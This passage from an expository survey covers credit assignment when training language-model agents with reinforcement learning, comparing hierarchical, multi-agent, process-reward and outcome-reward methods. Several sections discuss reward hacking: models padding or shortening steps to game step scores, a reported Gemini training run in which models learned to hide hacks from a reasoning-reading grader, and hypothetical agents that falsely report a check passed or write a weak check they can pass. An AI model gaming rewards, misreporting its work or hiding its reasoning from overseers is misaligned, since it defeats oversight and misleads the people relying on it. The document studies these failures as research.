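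The reported score is the highest of 60 evaluations during a single training run, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. But the last evaluation still reached 96.09%, so this selection can't explain most of the lead. More seriously, surprise can come from wording as well as from a choice of action, as with APPO's rare nouns. An agent may also be confidently wrong. If it deletes the original early without hesitation, GACA gives less weight to the step-level comparison at the step where it could have exposed the mistake.

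### Comparing results across studies

These methods can't be ranked by their published scores, because the scores were obtained under different conditions. GiGPO's success rate on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model is 86.7% in its original published results and 93.3% with a later version of the training framework and a different history setting. This 6.6-point difference is more than three times GACA's lead over its strongest published rival on the same task. On WebShop, the rival was allowed 30 steps per task in its best results, while GACA was allowed 15.

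Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment and found such problems in many of them. Forty included a comparison with run-level credit, and 39 tested what their credit mechanism contributed. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget between methods, only 10 repeated the training to measure how much the results varied, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The papers weren't a random sample, so the exact proportions may not hold for the whole field. Zhang removed an earlier table of reported gains from the survey because the studies were too different to rank. Comparisons within a study, such as the ablations of VETTA and GACA, are therefore more informative than the headline scores, although even these are uncertain because each setting was trained only once.

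Computing time is another reason for care. GACA's extra calculations take 0.09 seconds in a training iteration of about 372 seconds, because they reuse probabilities the trainer already has. VETTA's critic keeps only two of the original model's 28 layers, which cut its median computing time on ALFWorld from 152 to 19.7 seconds per training step. Restarting runs from the middle takes much more computing time, which could instead be used for additional complete runs with cruder credit. Zhang found no systematic study of which is the better use of a fixed budget, but conjectures that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as runs get longer.

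## Who gets the credit when a plan is split into subgoals or delegated?

Suppose two models share the database migration. A manager decides what to do next, and a worker writes the commands. If the customer records never arrive, the final score is 0 whether the manager asked for the wrong thing or the worker did the right thing badly.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the old database holds both the current customer table and an outdated one. The manager picks the right table half the time. Whichever table the manager picks, the worker copies it correctly 80% of the time. The migration succeeds only if the manager picks the right table and the worker copies it correctly. The chance of success is then 0.4 at the start, 0.8 after the manager picks the right table, and 0 after it picks the wrong one.

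| What happened | Shared credit | Manager's own credit | Worker's own credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right table, good copy | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Right table, bad copy | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Wrong table, good copy | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong table, bad copy | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

Shared credit is the final reward minus the average of 0.4, and the last two columns show how much each decision changed the chance of success. Under shared credit, three of the four cases receive the same credit, including one in which the manager chose well. The separate credits add up to the shared credit and assign blame to the decision responsible, but computing them requires an estimate of the chance of success after the manager's choice. The worker also learns nothing from them about copying when the manager picks the wrong table.

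### Rewarding the worker for obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) was an early proposal to reward workers for following orders. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards their completion, "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". In the table above, the worker would get 1 for a good copy, even if it was told to copy the wrong table, and 0 for a bad one. This lets workers become competent long before the whole system first reaches its goal. But a worker that ignores a mistaken order and copies the right table gets nothing, even though it has saved the migration.

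The managers learn only from cases in which every level below followed its instructions, so a manager isn't blamed when a worker disobeys.

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then quarters of quarters. Each area had a manager, which could order a move to a neighbouring area or a search of the current one. The feudal system learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first, because many early moves didn't carry out any order. Later it learned much faster, and the same happened after the goal moved. They attributed the later advantage to exploration, since a manager could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze. They had made little effort to tune either method, so the size of the advantage means little.

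The workers also learned to carry out orders that the task never needed, which is useful if the goal may change but otherwise wasteful. A more serious problem is that each manager sees only a coarse version of the maze, so what happens next can depend on details it can't see. Dayan and Hinton warned that this may make a task insoluble.

### Good subtasks in a bad plan

Even perfect workers can produce a poor result if their subtasks are badly defined. Dietterich (2000) analysed this in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In MAXQ, a programmer divides the task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends. The value of a state is then a sum with one term per level. One example is a taxi that pays 1 for every action and earns 20 for delivering its passenger. The passenger is one square to the north, and the ride takes seven moves:

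$$10 = \underbrace{-1}_{\text{move north}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{rest of the drive}} + \underbrace{(-1)}_{\text{rest of the pick-up}} + \underbrace{12}_{\text{rest of the job}}.$$

Each level only has to learn what remains to be done after one of its subtasks ends, and it can ignore details that are irrelevant to its own task. In the taxi problem, MAXQ needs to store 632 values, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning.

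A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more reward. It is *recursively optimal* if each subtask is solved as well as possible by itself, given the solutions to the subtasks below it. MAXQ's learning algorithm guarantees only recursive optimality, which is the weaker of the two.

A robot can solve every subtask perfectly and still do worse than it could on the whole task. In Dietterich's example, two doors join two rooms, and a robot in the left room must reach a goal in the right one, with a reward of −1 for each move. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The first subtask is to leave the left room, and either door completes it equally well. If the robot is 1 move from the lower door and 3 from the upper, it takes the lower door because it is closer, and reaches the goal in 7 moves instead of 5.

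The programmer can fix this by adding a reward of −2 for the upper exit and −6 for the lower, but this requires knowing what each exit is worth before training. One earlier method starts with guesses and corrects them, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly, which may take as long as learning without a hierarchy. Other mistakes in the definitions can be worse. If the robot can also move west, and the second subtask counts leaving the right room as finishing, the robot may walk back and forth between the rooms forever.

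The migration has the same weakness if the subtask "get the data out of the old system" ends only when the original is deleted. The worker that does best on that subtask will then delete the original too early.

A penalty can also go to the wrong level. Dietterich gave the taxi a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel. The penalty comes during an ordinary move, but the mistake was a higher-level decision not to refuel. His solution was for the designer to split the reward by hand, so that the moves receive their usual penalty and the top level receives the fuel penalty. He expected this to be easy in most domains. It is probably harder when a language model creates its subtasks during the run, because nobody can divide the reward among them beforehand.

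### When the worker is still learning

If the manager and worker learn together, the same order has different effects as the worker improves. Early in training, when told to "move five metres forward", the worker might move the robot only one metre. Later it covers all five, so the manager's old records no longer match what the order does.

HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the records. The manager's order $g_t$ is a desired change in the robot's position, and the worker's reward is the negative of the distance still to go:

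$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert.$$

Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the order in it with one that would probably make the current worker act as the old worker did. In the example, the order becomes "move one metre", while the movements and the reward stay the same. HIRO chooses from ten candidates: the original order, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change.

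With a simulated four-legged robot, HIRO reached success rates of 99% in a maze, 92% when the robot had to push a block aside, and 66% when it had to push a block into a gap and cross over it. An agent without a hierarchy made almost no progress. The 2019 experiments on similar tasks suggest that much of this advantage comes from exploration. Leaving out the correction often did little harm, but it hurt performance on the two tasks with blocks.

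Nachum and colleagues also tried a simpler solution. They trained the worker first, froze it, and then trained only the manager. This did better than HIRO on a simple object-gathering task but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where different stages needed different movements. Freezing the worker keeps the meaning of the manager's orders stable, but the worker can't learn skills that turn out to be necessary later.

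### Training only the manager

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm, in which a manager, the *orchestrator*, can call tools itself or create sub-agents that work in parallel. The sub-agents are fixed checkpoints of the model. Training updates only the orchestrator and treats the sub-agents' outputs as observations, like results from a search engine.

The Kimi Team gave two reasons for freezing the sub-agents, ambiguous credit and unstable training. Credit is ambiguous for the reason shown in the table above: "a correct final answer does not guarantee flawless subagent execution", and a wrong one doesn't mean that every sub-agent failed. Freezing also keeps the meaning of an order fairly stable, although it can shift when training switches from small sub-agents to larger ones.

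The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term scores the result of the whole task. The first rewards creating sub-agents, because an orchestrator may otherwise learn to do everything itself. That bonus alone would encourage it to create many pointless sub-agents, so the second term rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. Because such bonuses can change which policy is best, the team reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training.

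The limit on the length of a run also favours useful delegation. It counts *critical steps*, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group, so splitting off more work lowers the count only if it shortens the longest branch. If one orchestrator step starts three sub-agents that take 4, 6 and 10 steps, the count is 11, although the agents take 21 steps in all.

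| Benchmark | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. But these results don't show that freezing the sub-agents was the right choice, because the swarm was compared with a single agent, not with a swarm whose members all trained together. Part of the gain may come from keeping each agent's working text short. A single agent that discarded its accumulated history scored 74.9 on BrowseComp, which closes most of the gap. The third benchmark's tasks were designed to reward parallel work.

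Little public evidence exists about how other companies train delegation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey up to early May 2026, calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Kimi K2.6 raised the maximum from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but neither company has disclosed in its public documents whether it trains the coordination itself. Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into deciding when to create an agent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. None of the 84 works in the survey's collection had an explicit reinforcement learning method for deciding when to stop.

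### What one delegation can contain

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models coordinate sub-agents, treats creating a sub-agent as a single action that sets its role, model, tools and instructions. Everything the sub-agent then does, perhaps hundreds of commands, follows from that action.

Treating delegation as one action makes the orchestrator's credit much clearer. The trainer can estimate whether an instruction to a frozen sub-agent tends to lead to success, without dividing credit among the sub-agent's commands. But the sub-agent's behaviour then gets no reward or penalty of its own. If the sub-agent deletes the original table early, nothing goes wrong, and it reports that the data has moved, the orchestrator gets full credit for delegating. If the deletion does go wrong, the orchestrator may learn to word its instructions differently or to keep such jobs for itself, but the sub-agent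 learns nothing.

The manager may not be told about the deletion. In Agent Swarm, sub-agents return only the relevant outputs, not the full record of their work, which keeps the orchestrator's text short. Dayan and Hinton deliberately hid the same information, so a manager received word of whether its order had succeeded and what penalty this incurred, but not how it was carried out. This makes learning efficient, but anyone who wants to know what the workers did has to check their records separately.

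### Removing or replacing a message

Other methods train the workers too, so they must divide the credit. In Zhang's account of them, M-GRPO (2025) calculates one advantage for each agent's contribution to the team and another within each agent's own run. Dr. MAS (2026) replaces GRPO's shared average, comparing each agent's rewards only with that agent's own average. If a search agent's rewards average 0.9 and a coding agent's 0.3, a shared average of 0.6 makes ordinary searching look good and ordinary coding look bad. SHARP (2026) estimates Shapley values for agents and reports average gains of 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other multi-agent methods.

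A more direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to run the team without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, whose method is called CCPO. A Thinker writes some reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is

$$\Delta = R_{\text{together}} - R_{\text{Solver alone}}.$$

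The Thinker gets no reward if the Solver would have been right without it, whereas a shared reward would have credited the Thinker anyway. Subtracting the result without the agent doesn't work for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer. The Solver's reward instead combines the team's result with the result the Solver gets alone.

On the 500 problems of MATH500, CCPO beat a shared reward with all four models, but by only 1 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. Results elsewhere were mixed. On the AMC23 competition problems, one model's score rose from 20% to 35% and another's fell from 57.5% to 45%. CCPO also used extra computation for the runs without the Thinker, which the comparison didn't correct for.

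*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, a method that replaces a message instead of removing it. C3 goes back to the point where an agent wrote the message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the alternatives.

Removing a manager's instruction measures whether having a manager helped, while replacing it with the manager's average instruction measures whether it was better than average. Suppose a manager is equally likely to send one of three instructions, which lead to success with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the worker succeeds 60% of the time with no instruction. Removal gives the instructions credits of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, while replacement gives +0.2, 0 and −0.2. Chen and colleagues object that removal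 changes what the later agents read and so shifts all the credits at that point. This matters when comparing one agent's credit with another's, but it matters less for training the manager, because a constant shift only acts as a baseline.

C3's credits were fairly accurate for a team of two. With four continuations per message, its ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate estimate from 16 continuations. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data, and only 0.73 between two separate 16-continuation estimates. Training with C3 led to a score of 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% when the whole team shared one score and 69.3% with a critic. These averages over five training runs are more dependable than most results in this area, but each output was limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 improved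 the starting model by 2.26 points on average, and the critic-based method improved it by 1.17. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic-based method in that setting, because it regenerates only what comes after the replaced message.

Credit is harder to assign in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for the first message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the alternatives hardly differed in their effect on the result. The first agent in the longest chain may have had so little influence that there was almost no credit to assign to it.

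Like any method that restarts runs, C3 has to restore everything that affects what happens next. The written record is enough for teams that solve maths problems by reading each other's messages, but if a worker changes a database, the database has to be restored too.

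## Is it better to reward the steps or the result?

Most of the methods so far start from a final score and divide it among an agent's actions. A trainer can instead have someone judge the actions directly. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the migration worked. *Process supervision* gives feedback on each step. People can't grade millions of steps, so trainers usually collect some judgements and use them to train a *process reward model*, which scores new steps. An outcome reward model scores results by predicting whether an answer is right.

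Scoring a step assigns credit to it. If a reviewer gives the early deletion a good mark, training makes early deletion more likely, whether or not it helped. But a good mark could mean that the command ran without errors, that the job can still succeed, or that success has become more likely. In the database run, the deletion ran without errors and the job could still succeed, but the deletion lowered the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.6.

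### Right answers with wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The most process-based model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The most outcome-based model saw five worked examples, then wrote its own solutions and trained on those with the correct final answer. Both started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. At test time, each wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose one.

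Human raters then read solutions with correct final answers and looked for mistakes in the reasoning.

| Model learned from | Method of choosing a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
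| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Rewarding the steps and rewarding the result led to similar numbers of wrong answers, although a final answer takes only one to four tokens of human labelling and a full solution takes hundreds. The models' reasoning differed, however. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model rewarded for the result correctly calculated 12 masks in two days, but wrote in one of its steps that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

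The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough. The same change would move the 11.4% to 4.8% or 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap.

The outcome reward model also learned to judge individual steps, although its labels were based only on final answers. Its predictions for steps agreed with human judgements of those steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the final answer. When they trained the outcome-based model on this reward model's scores instead of on final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

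### Choosing among many solutions

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, reported a much larger advantage for process supervision. The study used models built on GPT-4 and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The process reward model trained on these labels then chose one of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems, and its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

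The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. The team therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every size of dataset. Outcome labels based on the large model, which accepted a solution only if every step looked right, also worked noticeably better than those based on checking the final answer. So part of the weakness of outcome supervision is that it rewards correct answers reached through faulty steps.

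Lightman and colleagues attribute the rest to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a label of "wrong" gives little information. Their labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution, so the step labels give the same information as an outcome label when the solution is correct, and also show where the first mistake is when it is incorrect.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, but Lightman and colleagues' data suggest that a little process supervision works about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. GSM8K problems also take fewer steps, which leaves less to gain from locating an error. The studies also measured different things. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Uesato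 and colleagues did train on reward-model scores and got nearly equal results, with 12.9% wrong answers for the process reward model and 12.7% for the outcome reward model. A reward model that is good at choosing solutions isn't necessarily a good source of rewards, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, so in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with labels computed from a model's continuations. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, they had a 7-billion-parameter model finish the solution eight times from that point and compared its answers with the known one. A *soft* label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and a *hard* label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. VinePPO uses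 the same kind of restart during training, while *Math-Shepherd* uses it to build a dataset. A process reward model trained on that dataset can then score new steps without restarts.

The team used the hard labels and gave the model being trained a reward at the end of each step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with these rewards and with a single reward from an outcome reward model.

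| Model and test | Before | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards won in all four cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

A label of this kind depends on which model completes the task, since a stronger model will recover from more bad steps. Hard labels, which mark a step as good if any continuation succeeds, are especially likely to let bad steps through. After the early deletion in the database run, each continuation has a 0.6 chance of success, so the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is $1 - 0.4^8$, or 99.9%. Even a blunder that left each continuation only a 10% chance of success would be labeled good 57% of the time.

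*AutoPSV* (2024) also avoids running continuations. It trains a model on final results to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a partial solution, then labels steps by the relative change in that estimate. A drop larger than a set threshold marks the first error. The deletion lowers the chance from 0.7 to 0.6, a drop of 14%, so it would count as an error if the threshold were 10%. If the agent spread the same loss over five smaller commands, each drop would be about 3%, and none would count.

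The early deletion can therefore get very different scores, depending on the definition:

| Meaning of the score | Score for the early deletion |
|---|---|
| Can the job still succeed without undoing this step? (the test for a major mistake in Uesato and colleagues' instructions) | Yes, so no major mistake |
| Does at least one of eight continuations succeed? | Almost certainly 1 |
| What fraction of continuations succeeds? | About 0.6 |
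| How much did the chance of success change? | −0.1 |

Only the last of these discourages the deletion.

### Where does one step end?

In both the DeepMind and the OpenAI experiments, a step was a line of text. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write solutions with line breaks so that software could separate the steps easily. A line with a difficult factorisation counted as one step, and so did a line remarking that the problem looks tricky.

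Neutral steps caused trouble in the first phase of data collection, when labellers helped to build solutions one step at a time. A step counted as neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and the solution could continue from it if no positive step was available. Some solutions got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable but neutral steps. In the second phase, labellers graded complete solutions instead.

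The number of steps also affects how a process reward model compares whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get the probability that every step is correct. If the scores were exact probabilities, it wouldn't matter how a solution was divided into steps, just as the probability of a turn equals the product of its tokens' probabilities. But a real reward model rarely gives even a trivial step a score of exactly 1. If it gives each one 0.99, ten harmless extra steps reduce a solution's score by about 10%. The team noted this slight bias against solutions with many steps, but it made little difference to their results. Using the lowest step score instead of the product gave 77.6%, compared with 78.2%.

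DeepSeek gave up process rewards partly because it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the company trained its reasoning model, lists process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A learned reward model also encourages *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, but judged the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

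*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 model, using simple rules that checked the answer and the format rather than step rewards. This worked very well, which shows that step rewards aren't necessary for learning long chains of reasoning, but not that they would fail on other kinds of tasks. A mathematics problem has an answer that a program can check, and the model can easily attempt it many times.

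### The trouble with adding up scores

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of rewards. If each step gets a score between 0 and 1, a solution with four perfect steps earns 4.0, while one with ten steps that each score 0.9 earns 9.0. The model can therefore raise its reward by writing more steps, even if they make the solution worse.

| Way of combining the scores | Four steps at 1.0 | Ten steps at 0.9 |
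|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Product | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Scores that measure the chance of success have this problem even when they are perfectly accurate. The four turns of the migration would earn 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.1. An agent that checked the finished result five more times would earn 8.1 for the same migration. Rewarding the *change* in the chance of success avoids this, because each additional check then earns nothing. This is an example of potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues studied.

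This kind of padding occurs in practice. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) tested several popular reward models as sources of step rewards and found that the models in training learned to produce nonsensical text or unnecessary reasoning steps. It proposes two remedies. Clip limits how much a model can gain from high step scores. Delta uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the terms cancel and the total stays bounded for any number of steps. With these changes, process reward models did improve training, although the experiments only covered models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

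*Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum itself. Its method, PURE, maximises the lowest step score:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big],$$

where $r_i$ is the score of step $i$. The worst step alone determines the value of the solution. This matches how Math-Shepherd ranks finished solutions, and it removes the reward for padding. Suppose three steps score 1.0 and one scores 0.2. Adding six more perfect steps raises the average from 0.8 to 0.92, but the minimum is still 0.2.

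If the reward is the minimum step score, a model may learn to write very little, because each additional step is another chance to score badly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists overly short solutions as a known form of reward hacking, along with meaningless repetition and reasoning that never solves the problem. The minimum also still depends on where steps end. A paragraph with one false sentence might score 0.5 as a single step, while the false sentence would score 0.1 as its own step.

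Judging a whole attempt by its worst step makes more sense for proofs than for agents. One false line in a proof usually ruins everything after it, but an agent often tries a command, reads the error message and corrects the command. Judged by its worst step, a run in which the agent repaired a mistake scores no better than one in which it left the mistake alone.

### How much does the result already reveal?

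If a trainer has enough results, it may be possible to work out the step rewards from them. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied when this works. They consider a fixed set of runs by an old policy, where the trainer knows only the total reward $R$ of each run. The trainer looks for a reward function $\hat r$ whose step rewards add up to the right totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{\text{runs}} \Big(\sum_h r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2.$$

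The trainer then uses $\hat r$ as if it were step data, but errors in $\hat r$ can cancel. If $\hat r$ overrates one step by 0.3 and underrates another by 0.3, the total is still right. A new policy that takes only the overrated step would look better than it is.

The theorem limits this error for any new policy $\pi$. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

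The left side is the difference between the policy's estimated and true return. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of runs, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ the allowed probability of failure. The important quantity is the *coverage* $C$, the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often the new and old policies take an action in a state. Standard guarantees for learning from step data also depend on $C$.

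Before this result, the obvious analysis compared whole runs, which can give much larger ratios. Suppose a task has 20 choices between two options. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the first option. At each choice, the new policy takes the first option twice as often as the old one, so $C = 2$ if the state records only which choice comes next. But the old policy produces the new policy's whole run only once in $2^{20}$ attempts on average, so the ratio for whole runs is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

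The proof depends on different runs passing through the same state. Suppose some runs reach "copy complete" by a route that $\hat r$ overrates, and others by a route that it underrates. For the totals to be correct in both groups, $\hat r$ would have to underrate the later steps in the first group and overrate them in the second. It can't, because the later steps start from the same state in both groups and $\hat r$ must score them alike. The errors therefore appear in the totals, where the trainer can find them.

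For language models, this condition often fails. If the state is the entire text so far, two runs that differ in a single early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues point out that the two kinds of coverage then become essentially the same. In the example, $C$ would rise from 2 to about a million. The theorem still holds, and step data suffers from the same poor coverage, but the guarantee is too weak to be very useful. An agent's environment may help if its real state is simpler than the transcript. Many different transcripts could end with the same files in the same database, but the trainer would need to know which differences in the text are irrelevant.

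For the same coverage and accuracy, the number of runs the guarantee requires grows with the cube of the number of turns, $H^3$, so 64 turns require 4,096 times as many runs as 4 turns. The true reward function must also be among those the trainer considers.

The theorem is also limited because its "step data" are only the pieces of the total reward. If the migration pays 1 for success at the end and nothing before, the pieces are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and recording them adds no information beyond the result. A reviewer who calls the deletion a mistake provides different information, an opinion on how the rest of the job is likely to go. The theorem therefore shows that outcome data can contain more information than people had assumed, but it doesn't show that such reviews are useless.

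Jia and colleagues also show that if the step rewards are the exact advantages of some fixed policy, maximising their sum leads to the same best policy as maximising the real reward. This holds for any fixed policy, because the expected sum of the advantages is the new policy's return minus the fixed policy's return, which is constant. They also prove that using action values $Q$ as step rewards can lead to a worse policy. This is a reason against summing raw success rates from continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's soft labels, as rewards.

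### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Feedback can also be applied to the wrong part of an output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

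If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have increased from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the training by the model's vocabulary would have seen a great improvement, even though the model was hacking more often.

Suppose the migration agent skips the final check but reports that it passed. If the grader reads the agent's reasoning, a run that includes the sentence "I'll skip the check" is easier to catch than one that doesn't. Among runs that skip the check, those without the sentence therefore get higher rewards on average, so training favours leaving it out. If the grader sees only the commands and the report, both kinds of run get the same score, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the sentence out.

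The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, but Google could compare it with a similar run done after the grader lost access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Cheng notes that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

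The incident complicates an argument for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues considered it inherently safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people approve of. Uesato and colleagues warned that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent how a model reaches its answer, especially where deception is possible. Google's run supports the warning. Rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning can teach a model to write it while its actions stay the same. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

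### Step rewards for agents that use tools

A tool call is in some ways easier to judge than a line of reasoning, because it has a clear beginning and end and software can observe what it does. But a tool call is rarely right or wrong the way a line of algebra is. Deleting the original table, for example, is a required step in the migration, and it is a mistake only because of when it happens. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, so process reward models for agents have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

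Of the 42 papers in Zhang's audit, 32 proposed methods that respond to the lack of reliable checks on intermediate steps, more than for any of the other five problems in the survey. Twenty dealt with the mixture of different kinds of action. A score of 0.8 may mean different things for a line of reasoning, a database command and a message to another agent, but a trainer who adds the scores up treats them as equal. Zhang treats both HCAPO's scores and those of process reward models as substitutes for credit until someone has checked them against real continuations.

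*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* objects that a model can game a learned judge of steps, and that people can't easily see how the judge reaches its scores. Using one brings back weaknesses that automatic checking had removed from the judging of results. The paper instead proposes *contracts*, which specify what each basic operation takes in and returns. A program then checks whether the operation kept to its contract. For copying, it could confirm that the output is a complete table with the right columns. This check needs no human step labels, and the agent can't pass it by sounding convincing.

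However, the early deletion would still pass any simple check. A designer could add a rule against deleting any table before someone has verified its copy. The early deletion would then fail, but only because a person had foreseen that mistake.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. By that standard, the migration needs both. A program can reliably confirm that all the records arrived, but that check is incomplete because it doesn't count the time customers couldn't access their data. Assigning credit for the final result more accurately wouldn't fix this, since the lost access isn't part of that result. The trainer would have to include availability in the reward or have someone judge the deletion when it happens.

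## Can rewarding one step at a time prevent multi-step cheating?

Most training methods credit earlier steps with later rewards, even when an overseer scores every step. An early step can then be rewarded for making a later cheat possible, although it looked harmless when the overseer scored it. One way to prevent this is to reinforce each step based only on its own score.

Suppose the migration agent first writes the check that will decide whether the job succeeded, and then moves the data. It tends to make small errors when copying. A check that compares every record would catch them, but one that only counts rows would not. The overseer considers both checks correct and slightly prefers the thorough one. The scores in this example are invented.

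| Check the agent writes | Approval of the check | Later reward for passing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares every record | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Counts rows | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
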